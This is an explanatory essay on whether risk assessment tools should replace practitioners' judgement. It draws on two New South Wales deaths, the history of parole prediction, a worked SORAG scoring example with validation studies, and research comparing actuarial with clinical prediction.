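# Should a Risk Assessment Tool Be Allowed to Reduce the Need for Professional Judgement?

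## The question and the tools it concerns

A risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that turns information about a person into an estimate or category of risk, sometimes with a recommended action. Parole boards use these tools to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk of stroke, and child protection services to estimate a child's risk of harm. The practitioner is the professional who assesses the person or acts on the assessment, such as a psychologist, social worker, doctor, probation officer or parole board member. Researchers and practitioners have disagreed for almost a century about how much of the practitioner's judgement a fixed procedure should replace.

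### Two deaths in New South Wales

*Decision-making technologies* (Wallace, 2013), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, begins with two deaths in New South Wales, Australia. Practitioners judged badly in the first case, and in the second they followed a system when they should have used their judgement.

Ebony was seven years old when she died of chronic starvation and neglect on 3 November 2007. The New South Wales child protection department had known her family for years and had removed her younger sister. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *The death of Ebony* (2009), the department received nine reports about the three remaining children in 2005 and 2006. Staff rated three as high risk, but no caseworker visited the family in response to any of the nine. After a further report in 2007, two caseworkers went to the house and saw Ebony's older sisters, who looked physically normal for their ages.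 They did not see Ebony. Her sisters said she was next door, and her father said she was asleep in her room. The caseworkers' manager knew they had not seen her, but "did not think there would be anything different for Ebony". The Ombudsman called this assumption "fundamentally flawed". The department already had information that Ebony had significant disabilities, could not talk and had never attended school, and that no professional had seen her that year.

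In 2006, 17-year-old David Iredale became separated from his friends on a bushwalk in the Blue Mountains, west of Sydney. He rang the emergency number seven times and spoke to three ambulance operators. In one 40-second call, he told the operator that he was lost and without water, and he named the walking track and the river he was heading for. She kept asking for a street until the line dropped out. Wallace recounts that the call system required an address and that one operator believed she needed one before she could ask for anything else. Two of the operators asked for an address or other details of his whereabouts at least 15 times. David died of dehydration before searchers found him. In *Coroner lambasts inept triple-0*, Stapleton (2009) reported for *The Australian* that the coroner called the operators' "relentless focus" on an address astonishing. The coroner also found that David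 might have died even if the operators had handled the calls properly.

Both cases are imperfect examples. Ebony's caseworkers had heavy workloads, and the department closed most of the earlier reports because of "competing priorities". One of David's operators admitted that her mind was not on the job, and the coroner wanted a review of the 12-hour shifts. The ambulance software was also not strictly a risk assessment tool, since it gave no estimate of risk. It resembled one because its designers had decided in advance which information mattered, and because it worked well enough on ordinary calls that the operators kept following it on an unusual one.

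Wallace points out that the official responses went in opposite directions on how much freedom practitioners should have. After Ebony's death, a commission of inquiry recommended a trial of Structured Decision Making, a set of American tools that guide caseworkers through fixed questions to a presumptive decision. It also supported automatic reminders of essential steps such as seeing the child. After David's death, the coroner recommended that operators receive the training and authority to override their system.

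New South Wales used Structured Decision Making from 2010, according to The Wire's *Structured Decision Management needs to be abolished*. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice stopped using it in 2024 because it "had cultural bias", according to the department's *Keeping Aboriginal children with their families*. Queensland had already dropped a similar tool in 2022 after a finding of racial bias, according to AbSec (2024), the peak body for Aboriginal children and families in New South Wales. The replacement in New South Wales is still a structured assessment. The department describes it as a way to help practitioners gather and analyse information. Instead of four risk levels from low to very high, it gives a finding on whether a child is in need of care and protection.

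The other problem in Ebony's case, a lack of resources to act on reports, has outlasted the tool. In 2026, the NSW Ombudsman's *No capacity to allocate* found that closing reports for this reason had become "business as usual" in the department. The department was closing 65 per cent of reports of significant risk without an assessment, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Government-led overhaul of NSW outside-of-home care system sparks calls for independent watchdog*. Three of the reports about Ebony's family already carried a high rating, so a better estimate of risk would not have helped her much if nobody was free to act on it.

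### Three ways of using a tool

A tool can be very simple. Wallace gives the example of CHADS2, a score for predicting strokes. The doctor gives points for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, diabetes and an earlier stroke. Guidance at the time recommended warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for patients with two or more points. The score therefore gives both an estimate of stroke risk and a recommended action.

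Practitioners use tools in three main ways. An actuarial tool combines its items by a fixed formula derived from the recorded outcomes of earlier cases. The practitioner establishes the facts and the formula determines the result, so two practitioners who score the facts alike must reach the same result.

In structured professional judgement, the practitioner rates a set list of risk factors and then decides the risk level without a formula. The HCR-20, a widely used guide to assessing the risk of violence, works this way. The practitioner must consider every factor on the list but may conclude that one, such as a recent and specific threat, outweighs all the others.

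In the loosest arrangement, a professional treats the tool's result as advice and uses unstructured judgement, which means estimating risk without a fixed list of factors or a formula. A parole board member, for example, might read the score and the prison file, interview the prisoner, and give the score whatever weight seems right.

The same formula can serve in more than one of these ways, depending on an organisation's rules for its staff. Under Structured Decision Making, a caseworker could depart from the presumptive decision, but the developers wanted written reasons and a supervisor's approval. The presumptive decision would have been only advice without those conditions, and a final decision if the developers had allowed no departures.

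### From the parole tables to current tools

The first actuarial tool in criminal justice came from Illinois. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) describes how parole worked there before the tool was introduced. In the mid-1920s the state held more than seven thousand prisoners, and a supervisor with three assistants had to decide which of them to release. They reviewed only some of the cases and spent two or three minutes with the prisoner in each. A research team that studied the system in 1927 and 1928 reported that paroled prisoners had been "guessed out of" prison. The team found papers jammed into files so disordered that one could take a day or more to read.

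Ernest Burgess, a sociologist on the team, examined the records of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, to find out which facts were associated with parole violations. He looked at each man's offence, work record, punishments in prison, age, father's nationality and "social type", such as hobo, gangster, farm boy or ne'er-do-well. Burgess then scored each man on 21 factors, giving a point for every factor that placed him in a group with a better parole record than average. Of the men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5 per cent violated parole, compared with 76 per cent of those with 2 to 4 points.

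The contrast is striking, but it probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Burgess tested the score on the same men whose records he had used to build it. He also gave every factor the same weight, regardless of how strongly it was related to the outcome.

The Illinois parole board began using the system in 1932 and 1933. A 1933 law provided for sociologists and actuaries to make predictions about every man considered for parole, and Ferris Laune became "Sociologist and Actuary" at the prison in Joliet. The actuaries forecast each man's chance of success, but the board still made the decision, so the first actuarial tool was advisory. By 1961 only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions. When the method spread in the 1970s, the lists of factors had become much shorter. The United States Parole Commission's Salient Factor Score had seven items, most of them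 about earlier offending, and did not include the social types.

Designers of later tools added factors that can change, such as employment and drug use, and then linked the assessment to a plan for treatment and supervision. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* divides this development into four generations, the first being unaided professional judgement, and holds that the later generations "do not replace professional judgment". *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) stresses that some tools serve to predict reoffending and others to reduce it. An item that is good for the first purpose may be useless for the second. For example, a man's age at his first conviction may help to predict whether he will reoffend, but treatment cannot change it.

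### Base rates, errors and the AUC

Arguments about these tools depend on a few statistical terms. One is the base rate, the share of a population in which the predicted event happens. If a parole board is considering 1,000 prisoners, and 100 of them would commit a violent offence within five years of release, the base rate is 10 per cent.

Suppose also that the board's staff use a tool to class 250 of the prisoners as high risk, and that 70 of these would reoffend. The other 180 are false positives, people who would not reoffend but may be kept in prison because of their classification. The 750 prisoners in the lower category include the remaining 30 who would reoffend. These are false negatives, and somebody may get hurt if they are released.

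The meaning of a high-risk label depends heavily on the base rate. In the example, 70 of the 250 people with the label would reoffend, or 28 per cent. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. Suppose that only 20 of another 1,000 prisoners would reoffend, and that the tool separates the two groups exactly as well as before. Staff again correctly label 70 per cent of those who would reoffend, which is 14 people, and wrongly label 20 per cent of the rest, which is 196. Of the 210 people now classed as high risk, only one in fifteen would reoffend, because reoffending is rarer among these prisoners.

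Researchers often summarise a tool's performance with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if two men who reoffended scored 9 and 4, and three who did not scored 6, 3 and 1, there are six ways to pair a man who reoffended with one who did not. The man who reoffended has the higher score in every pair except the one with scores of 4 and 6, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83.

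The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If the tool's developers doubled every probability in its table, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is a separate property.

### Three positions

Vernon Quinsey, Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Catherine Cormier, who developed several actuarial tools for violent offenders, want tools to replace practitioners' predictions. In their book *Violent Offenders* (1998), they advised "the complete replacement of existing practice with actuarial methods" (quoted in Gottfredson and Moriarty, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*). They argue from evidence that formulas usually predict at least as well as practitioners, and often better. Gottfredson and Moriarty list some likely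 reasons: people use information inconsistently, neglect base rates, and give weight to facts that do not predict the outcome. If the formula predicts better, a practitioner who mixes in a personal impression will tend to make the estimate worse, and the extra errors harm prisoners and future victims.

Wallace accepts much of this evidence but draws a different conclusion. He argues that practitioners have a moral responsibility to use a tool that has proved more reliable than their own judgement, and that a preference for familiar methods is no excuse for refusing. But they should keep authority over the decision, and they must check that the assessment is appropriate, thorough and fair, and that it contributes to the client's wellbeing. A patient's CHADS2 score may indicate warfarin when the patient is dying of something else or runs a greater risk of uncontrolled bleeding. Wallace thinks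 practitioners should deliberate together rather than decide alone, so that the strengths of some make up for the weaknesses of others. Gottfredson and Moriarty also want to keep a place for human judgement, partly because a practitioner may recognise a rare event that the formula leaves out.

Supporters of structured professional judgement think careless prediction can be corrected without a formula. They attribute the problems of unaided judgement largely to its lack of structure, and argue that a list of well-supported risk factors can provide that structure while leaving the practitioner free to consider how the factors work together in one person's life. They can cite a 2005 study of criminal offenders, which Gottfredson and Moriarty discuss, in which judgements made with the HCR-20 were as strongly related to later violence as the actuarial scores were. One sample cannot settle the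 question, but the result is evidence against treating all professional judgement as equally poor.

None of the three positions is a defence of unaided judgement as it was in Illinois in the 1920s. They also overlap more than the slogans suggest, because prediction is only part of a practitioner's work. Someone could use a formula for every prediction and still agree with Wallace that a human being must decide what to do about each prediction.

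### The steps of an assessment

It helps to separate the pieces of work that go into an assessment, since a tool may be well suited to one of them and useless for another:

- scoring the facts, for example deciding whether a man's drinking amounts to an alcohol problem;
- combining the scores into an estimate of risk;
- applying a figure that comes from a group to one person;
- handling exceptions, such as a caller who has no street address to give;
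- weighing values, such as one person's liberty against the safety of others;
- answering for the decision to the person affected, and perhaps to a court or a coroner.

Two tools are especially useful for testing how much a formula can do at each step. The Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) is a real 14-item tool that Quinsey and his colleagues developed to predict violent reoffending, including sexual violence, by men with sexual offences. The Super Actuarial Risk Assessment Tool (SARAT) is a hypothetical, practically perfect tool that Wallace invented. An objection to the SORAG may rest only on its errors, in which case a more accurate tool would remove it. An objection that still applies to the SARAT must rest on something other than inaccuracy.

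## How an actuarial tool turns a case file into a probability: the SORAG

The SORAG grew out of an earlier tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG). Quinsey and his colleagues built the VRAG from the records of 618 men who had been treated or assessed at Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, Canada. Over an average follow-up of about seven years, 31 per cent of the men committed another violent offence. The researchers coded many facts about each man and kept those that different raters scored alike and that distinguished the men who became violent again from the rest.

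The SORAG adapts the VRAG for men with sexual offences. It keeps ten of the VRAG's twelve items, drops two about the victim of the latest offence, and adds four: the man's history of violence, his earlier convictions for sexual offences, the age and sex of his victims, and the result of a test of sexual arousal. Its developers tried an early version on 178 men with sexual offences, of whom 28 per cent committed another sexual offence and 40 per cent committed a violent offence of some kind, sexual offences included.

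The SORAG gives each answer points according to how strongly that answer was associated with reoffending, whereas Burgess's parole table used equal points. Suppose 40 per cent of the men in a sample reoffended, including 50 per cent of those who had never married and 30 per cent of those who had. "Never married" would then add points and "married" would subtract them, and a wider gap between the two rates would mean more points added or subtracted.

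Some of the weights look odd at first, such as the three points taken off a man's score for a diagnosis of schizophrenia. They look odd because they compare him with the other men in the developers' research, who were mostly high-risk, rather than with the general public.

### Scoring one man

The State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, a form that assessors complete within 60 days of a person's admission, lists the items and weights from the developers' book. Scoring an invented man, Paul, shows how they work. Paul is 31 and in prison for sexually assaulting an adult woman when he was 29. That assault is his index offence, the offence that led to the assessment.

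Two of the items need specialists. A phallometric test measures changes in a man's penis while he sees or hears sexual material, to find out whether children or violence arouse him. For the Psychopathy Checklist, a trained assessor uses the file, and usually an interview, to rate traits such as callousness and lack of remorse, giving a total score out of 40.

| Item | Points available | Paul's file | Paul's points |
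|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lived with both biological parents to age 16 (unless a parent died) | Yes −2; no +3 | Parents separated when he was nine | +3 |
| 2. Problems at elementary school | None −1; slight or moderate +2; severe +5 | Two suspensions for truancy | +2 |
| 3. Signs of alcohol problems, out of five | None −1; one or two 0; three +1; four or five +2 | Father's alcoholism, his own adult drinking, alcohol in the index offence | +1 |
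| 4. Marital status | Ever married, or lived with a partner for six months −2; never +1 | Lived with a girlfriend for two years | −2 |
| 5. Score for earlier nonviolent offences | 0: −2; 1 or 2: 0; 3 or more: +3 | One burglary, scoring 2 | 0 |
| 6. Score for earlier violent offences | 0: −2; 1 or 2: 0; 3 or more: +6 | One assault, scoring 2 | 0 |
| 7. Earlier convictions for sexual offences | None −1; one or two +1; three or more +5 | None | −1 |
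| 8. Sexual offences only against girls under 14 | Yes 0; no +4 | No | +4 |
| 9. Failure on earlier bail, probation or parole | No 0; yes +3 | Broke bail conditions | +3 |
| 10. Age at index offence | 39 or over −5; 34 to 38 −2; 28 to 33 −1; 27: 0; 26 or under +2 | 29 | −1 |
| 11. Any personality disorder | No −2; yes +3 | No | −2 |
| 12. Schizophrenia | Yes −3; no +1 | No | +1 |
| 13. Phallometric test | All results normal −1; no test 0; any deviant result +1 | No test | 0 |
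| 14. Psychopathy Checklist score | 9 or under −3; 10 to 14 −1; 15 to 24: 0; 25 to 34 +4; 35 or over +12 | 22 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+8** |

For items 5 and 6, each type of offence has a seriousness score: 28 for homicide, 8 for the armed robbery of a bank, 2 for a simple assault, 1 for a minor theft. The assessor multiplies that score by the number of times the man was arrested or charged for the offence, including as a juvenile, and adds up the results. This means a man can gain points for an arrest that never led to a conviction. On item 6, every total of 3 or more for violent offences earns the same six points, so a man with one assault causing bodily harm gets the same result as a man with two homicides.

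According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's short profile of the tool, *Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, gathering the answers takes between one and four hours and does not require an interview with the man. Adding up the points then takes seconds.

### From the total to a rate

The developers grouped the possible totals into nine bands. For each band, they calculated the share of men who had committed a new violent offence within seven years and within ten. MacDonald (2017) reproduces the resulting table in *Using the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)* and attributes it to the second edition of the developers' book.

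| Band | SORAG score | Reoffended within 7 years | Reoffended within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −9 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | −9 to −4 | doubtful | doubtful |
| 3 | −3 to +2 | 23% | 39% |
| 4 | +3 to +8 | 39% | 59% |
| 5 | +9 to +14 | 45% | 59% |
| 6 | +15 to +19 | 58% | 76% |
| 7 | +20 to +24 | 58% | 80% |
| 8 | +25 to +30 | 75% | 89% |
| 9 | +31 or more | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the second band are doubtful because MacDonald's copy has 15 per cent at seven years and 12 per cent at ten, and the share of a group that has reoffended cannot fall over time. Either someone copied a figure wrongly, or the two columns describe different groups of men, which could happen if some had been free for seven years but not yet for ten. The copy also has no band for a score of exactly 31, which presumably belongs in the top one. Anyone using the table in a real case should therefore check the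 developers' own publications. Their 2015 norms also put a score of 20 in the seventh band, with rates of 51 per cent after five years and 76 per cent after twelve.

Paul's score of 8 puts him at the top of the fourth band, which covers scores from 3 to 8. Among the men in that band in the developers' research, 39 per cent reoffended violently within seven years and 59 per cent within ten. It is harder to say whether either figure is also Paul's own risk.

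The developers counted violent offences of every kind in these percentages, although the Bureau of Justice Assistance lists the SORAG's predicted outcome as sexual recidivism. A man who beat someone up in a bar would therefore count as a reoffender. The chance that a man in Paul's band will commit another sexual offence is lower than 39 per cent, but the table does not give that figure.

The rates also rise unevenly. A man with 2 points has a ten-year rate of 39 per cent. One more point would raise it to 59 per cent, but the next eleven points would not change it. Real risk is unlikely to rise this way. The jumps probably come from the small numbers of men in each band and from the cut-offs between bands.

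The 100 per cent rate in the top band means that every man in the developers' research who scored that high reoffended, but very few men score that high. If there were only eight, and the true risk for such men was 70 per cent, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that all eight would reoffend (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058) and the table would show 100 per cent. With 80 men, this would be practically impossible. The rate is therefore evidence of a very high risk but not of certainty, and a practitioner who told a court that a man was certain to reoffend would be misreading it.

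Some organisations use labels instead of percentages. Assessors in Tennessee call a score of 2 or lower low risk, 3 to 19 medium and 20 or higher high. Paul is a medium risk on this scale, but so is a man with 19 points, whose band has a seven-year rate of 58 per cent. The state makes the cut-off at 20 less abrupt by telling assessors to write "medium to high" for scores just below it.

### Judgement inside the scoring

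The formula is fixed, but two practitioners may score the same facts differently. The developers' scoring notes, which the State of Tennessee attaches to its form, show how often an assessor has to interpret the file.

Even the index offence can be unclear. One man at Oak Ridge had sexually assaulted his daughter many times over a decade, and the developers took the first assault as the index offence. This choice affects the age item. If such a man was 30 at the first assault and 40 at the last, he would score −1 under the developers' rule but −5 if an assessor used the last assault.

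Assessors must also decide what counts as violence. The developers call the line between violent and nonviolent offences "somewhat arbitrary". They do not simply follow the law, because Canadian law classes bigamy as an offence against the person and robbery as an offence against property. Assessors count a robbery as nonviolent unless the police reports show that someone got hurt. A man convicted of mischief should get the score for serious arson if the file shows that he burned down a house. For offences too rare to be on the list, the assessor picks the nearest equivalent, such as kidnapping for a hijacking.

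When the file lacks information for an item, the assessor scores it as zero, but zero is not always neutral. The item about living with both parents is otherwise scored either −2 or +3, so a man with no childhood records gets a score that is impossible for a man with records. Ducro and Pham, in *Convergent, Discriminant and Predictive Validity of Two Instruments to Assess Recidivism Risk*, ask whether assessors should adjust for missing items in some other way. When sources conflict, assessors in Tennessee enter both the highest and the lowest possible scores.

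The psychopathy item can add 12 points, more than any other item and about the width of two bands. It also depends heavily on clinical judgement. If nobody has rated the man on the checklist, the assessor can instead use eight yes-or-no questions about his childhood and youth, but these can add no more than 3 points. A man who would score 35 on the checklist could therefore score at least 9 points lower on the SORAG because no trained rater was available.

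These choices can add up. Paul's file describes his earlier offence only as "assault", and under the scoring notes the assessor must assume the least serious type when details are missing. If a police report showed that the victim was injured, the offence would score 5 instead of 2, and Paul would gain six points. His two suspensions for truancy are a moderate school problem, but "several incidents" of truancy count as severe, so an assessor who found a few more absences in the school records could add three points. Another rater might give him 25 on the Psychopathy Checklist instead of 22, which would add four. With all three changes, Paul would have 21 points and a high-risk label, although nothing about him would have changed. His seven-year rate would be 58 per cent instead of 39, and his ten-year rate 80 per cent instead of 59.

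Trained raters seldom differ by that much. In Ducro and Pham's study, two research psychologists trained in the tool scored 75 cases, and their agreement on the total was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Earlier studies had found 0.93 to 0.96. This is good agreement, but it leaves some room for error. SORAG scores in the Belgian sample had a standard deviation of about nine points, so most men were within nine points of the average. With agreement of 0.87, the typical error in one rater's total is roughly three points (9 × √(1 − 0.87) ≈ 3.2), or about half a band. Busy practitioners with less training may well make larger errors.

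### Field tests in Austria and Belgium

A tool usually performs best on the people its developers used to build it, so tests on other populations matter more. In the largest test of the SORAG, *Actuarial Risk Assessment of Sexual Offenders*, Rettenberger, Rice and colleagues (2017) used the German version with 1,104 men released from the Austrian prison system and followed them for an average of six and a half years. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.74 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.78). Twelve of the 14 items were related to violent reoffending in the expected direction.

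The tool was slightly less accurate for sexual reoffending. It was also somewhat more accurate at ranking the risk of men with child victims than of men who had raped adults, although the difference was statistically significant only for reoffending of any kind. The study was not fully independent, because Rice and Harris, two of the SORAG's developers, were among its authors.

The Austrian researchers also compared their results with the Canadian norms. The two countries differed more in the reoffending rate at each score than in how each score ranked against other men's. One likely reason is that their base rates differ. Rettenberger, Briken and colleagues, in *Sexual Offender Recidivism Among a Population-Based Prison Sample*, found that only 6 per cent of 1,115 Austrian men with sexual offences had a new conviction for a sexual offence within five years of release. The figure among the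 178 men in the developers' early trial was 28 per cent. The follow-up periods and definitions were not identical, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. An Austrian parole board could have some confidence that Paul is a higher risk than a man with a score of −5, but it should not assume that his risk is 39 per cent.

The Belgian results were much weaker. Ducro and Pham followed 294 men for an average of just over nine years. The men had contact with specialist treatment teams in French-speaking Belgium. Ducro and Pham scored each man on the SORAG and its successor, the VRAG-R, and counted new convictions.

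| Type of new conviction | Men with a new conviction | AUC, SORAG | AUC, VRAG-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 25.9% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Violent, including sexual | 16.7% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sexual | 12.9% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Neither violent nor sexual | 11.9% | 0.71 | 0.75 |

For sexual offences, neither tool did significantly better than guessing. Both were best at predicting offences such as theft, although neither was designed for this. Ducro and Pham also tested 12 of the SORAG's items separately, and none significantly predicted sexual reoffending. The two psychiatric diagnoses had AUCs of almost exactly 0.5 for every type of reoffending except violent non-sexual offences, where personality disorder had an AUC of 0.54, which was still not significant.

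Chance alone probably does not explain the gap between the countries, because the confidence interval for violent reoffending in Belgium (0.52 to 0.69) does not overlap with the Austrian one. The Belgian men may have been harder to tell apart. Their highest score was 23, so none of them reached the top two bands, and it is harder to separate likely reoffenders from the rest when the most dangerous men are absent. All of the Belgian men also had some contact with a treatment team, which may have lowered the risk of some high scorers.

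The Belgian study also shows that results for subgroups can be unreliable. Only 64 men had victims who were all 14 or older, and four of them reoffended sexually, so the SORAG's high AUC of 0.89 for sexual reoffending in this group is weak evidence against the Austrian pattern. In another analysis, Ducro and Pham combined two items, marital status and failure on conditional release, and got an AUC of 0.65 for sexual reoffending, higher than the whole SORAG's. But they chose and tested these items on the same men, as Burgess had done, and they call the analysis preliminary. When sexual reoffending is the main concern, they recommend tools designed to predict it, such as the ten-item actuarial Static-99R.

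### The VRAG-R

The SORAG's developers no longer recommend it. In 2013 they released the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised (VRAG-R), a 12-item tool for violent men with or without sexual offences, and advised practitioners to use it instead of both the VRAG and the SORAG. Their main complaint about the SORAG was that it took too much work to score. Rice and Harris, in *Appraising Recidivism Risk of Sex Offenders*, give the psychiatric diagnoses as an example. *Risk Factors for Sexual Offenses Committed by Men*, a study of men with and without a low IQ, describes a similar problem with the psychopathy rating and the phallometric test, which take a long time and require special training.

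The developers built the VRAG-R from the records of 1,261 violent offenders, 745 of whom had committed sexual offences. They kept eight of the SORAG's items and added four. They dropped the diagnoses and kept only the part of the psychopathy rating that covers antisocial behaviour. Among the men with sexual offences, the new tool had an AUC of 0.74 for violent reoffending.

That figure comes from the men the developers used to build the tool, so it is probably slightly too favourable. But the Belgian comparison supports their decision, because the shorter tool ranked the men just as well as the SORAG. The items that demanded the most clinical judgement seem to have added little or nothing to the total's accuracy. At least for this kind of prediction, the developers could remove some of the practitioner's judgement from the scoring without worsening the ranking.

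*A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 15 studies with 3,932 participants in seven countries. The pooled AUC was 0.71 for reoffending of any kind, 0.72 for violent reoffending and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. The results for violence were consistent across studies and similar to those of other widely used tools. In two studies, however, the VRAG-R failed to predict violence by hospital inpatients.

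Most participants in the 15 studies were white men, only one study was entirely about women, and none took place in the United States. Au and colleagues rated all 15 at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers had analysed their data. Researchers rarely checked the VRAG-R's calibration, and only two studies reported a statistical test of it. There is reasonable evidence that the VRAG-R ranks men roughly correctly by their risk of violence, but much less evidence that the percentages attached to its scores are correct outside the population that produced them.

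## Do tools predict better than practitioners?

In 100 pairs of men, each with one who reoffended violently and one who did not, the VRAG-R would rank the wrong man as the higher risk in about 28. That is a lot of mistakes, but a parole board that rejects the tool still needs a forecast, and would have to get it from a practitioner with the same file, who also makes mistakes.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed this comparison in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). As Benjamin Recht explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), Meehl separated collecting facts from combining them. A clinician may be the only person who can observe a patient's behaviour and record the important parts of it. Once the facts are recorded, either a fixed rule or a person's judgement can turn them into a forecast. Meehl asked which is more accurate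 when both start from the same facts. He limited the question to forecasts with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole, and thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

### Why a formula can beat an expert

One reason is consistency. Suppose a psychologist and a formula assess the same 200 prisoners from the same facts. Half of the men have the kind of record associated with a 30 per cent reoffending rate, and for the other half the rate is 60 per cent. The formula predicts that nobody in the first group will reoffend and that everybody in the second will, so it is right about 70 men in the first group and 60 in the second, or 130 altogether.

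The psychologist also knows these rates and usually makes the same prediction. But for one man in five in each group, the psychologist predicts the opposite because of something unrelated to reoffending, such as a nervous manner.

| | Formula correct | Psychologist correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men with a 30% rate | 70 | 56 of 80, plus 6 of 20 |
| 100 men with a 60% rate | 60 | 48 of 80, plus 8 of 20 |
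| **Total** | **130** | **118** |

The psychologist gets 12 fewer men right than the formula does, despite having the same facts and knowing what they mean. Going against the formula for those 40 men would have helped only if the formula had been wrong about more than half of them.

A study of bail decisions by American judges found something similar. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, describes how Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions. When the researchers simulated letting the model decide the cases, it did better at reducing crime than the judges it imitated. A likely explanation is that the model reproduced the judges' general policy and left out much of the variation from case to case.

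Experts may also give facts the wrong weight. The judges in the same study often released high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor, and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. An actuarial tool gives few points to a fact that seems alarming but predicts little.

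Professionals may use fewer facts than they think. In a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. An experienced judge may therefore be using a cruder method than a 14-item formula.

A practitioner's standards can also drift over a day or a career. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that some judges become more likely to decide a case one way if they have just decided another the opposite way. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. This consistency becomes a disadvantage when the population changes and nobody updates the formula. Recht notes that medical risk assessments may go unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years.

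Practitioners also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. A parole board member may wait years to find out whether a released man reoffended, and will never find out what a man kept in prison would have done. In a study by Dressel and Farid (2018), people with no training read short descriptions of defendants and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. But the researchers told them after each prediction whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a study without this feedback, the tools did significantly better than the people.

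### From Burgess to the large reviews

In 1928 Ernest Burgess compared his parole score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists for men who appeared before the Illinois parole board. The psychiatrists could call a case uncertain, but the score gave a prediction for every man.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
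| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, cut-off of ten factors | 86% | 51% |

The score was about as accurate as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, without leaving out the difficult cases. The comparison probably overstates the score's accuracy, because Burgess did not test it on a new group.

In 1954, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared mechanical methods of prediction with clinicians' judgement. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the mechanical method was about as accurate as the clinician, or more accurate, in all but one. He followed new studies for decades and saw the same pattern.

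In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies comparing mechanical prediction with clinicians' judgement. Recht reports that mechanical prediction was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of the comparisons, and the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48 per cent. Clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6 per cent. The average advantage of mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent, according to *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal*, Palo Alto University's guide for forensic psychologists.

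Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians fell further behind formulas when they worked from clinical interviews. Many practitioners would expect an interview to help by revealing what the file leaves out, but it also gives them vivid impressions, such as of charm or remorse, that may have little to do with the outcome. Interviews can still be useful, because a trained rater can use one to score an item for a formula.

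A second large analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), gave similar results. Statistical methods were better in 52 per cent of 48 comparisons and clinicians in 10 per cent, with little difference in the rest. The statistical advantage was 13 per cent overall and 17 per cent for violent or criminal behaviour. It was smaller when clinicians knew the base rate, which suggests that they do worse partly because they lack information that others could give them. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence "not overwhelming" and asked both sides to be more temperate.

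These totals include forecasts of many kinds, from medical diagnosis to success in a job. The legal scholar Sonja Starr objected in 2014 that most of the studies came from "wholly different contexts", and that nobody had shown persuasively that tools predict reoffending better than judges do. When John Monahan reviewed the research on predicting violence in 1981, he found only five studies, and he estimated that clinicians who predicted violence were right at most a third of the time. But when Douglas Mossman reanalysed the early research in 1994, he found that clinicians could tell violent from nonviolent patients modestly better than chance, although actuarial methods still did better.

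### Weak studies and a stronger test

In a 2021 review, Viljoen and colleagues looked for every systematic review that compared structured with unstructured predictions of offending, and found nine. Six of these pooled their results statistically, and five of the six showed a significant advantage for structured methods on at least one outcome. However, none of the nine had comparing risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement as its main purpose.

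The researchers then examined the 46 original studies of unstructured judgement included in these reviews and rated 41 of them at high risk of bias. Thirty dated from the 1980s or earlier. Only 12 compared practitioners with a risk assessment tool on the same group of people.

Several of the flaws probably favoured the formulas. In 19 studies, researchers had no record of the practitioner's forecast and inferred it from a legal decision. A parole board may keep a low-risk man in prison because his crime was terrible, and the researchers would count that decision as a bad prediction. In many of the studies that used a statistical model, nobody had tested the model on a second sample. Researchers also scored all the structured assessments for research purposes, whereas most of the unstructured judgements came from professionals in their ordinary work. A tool may do less well when a busy probation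 officer fills it in.

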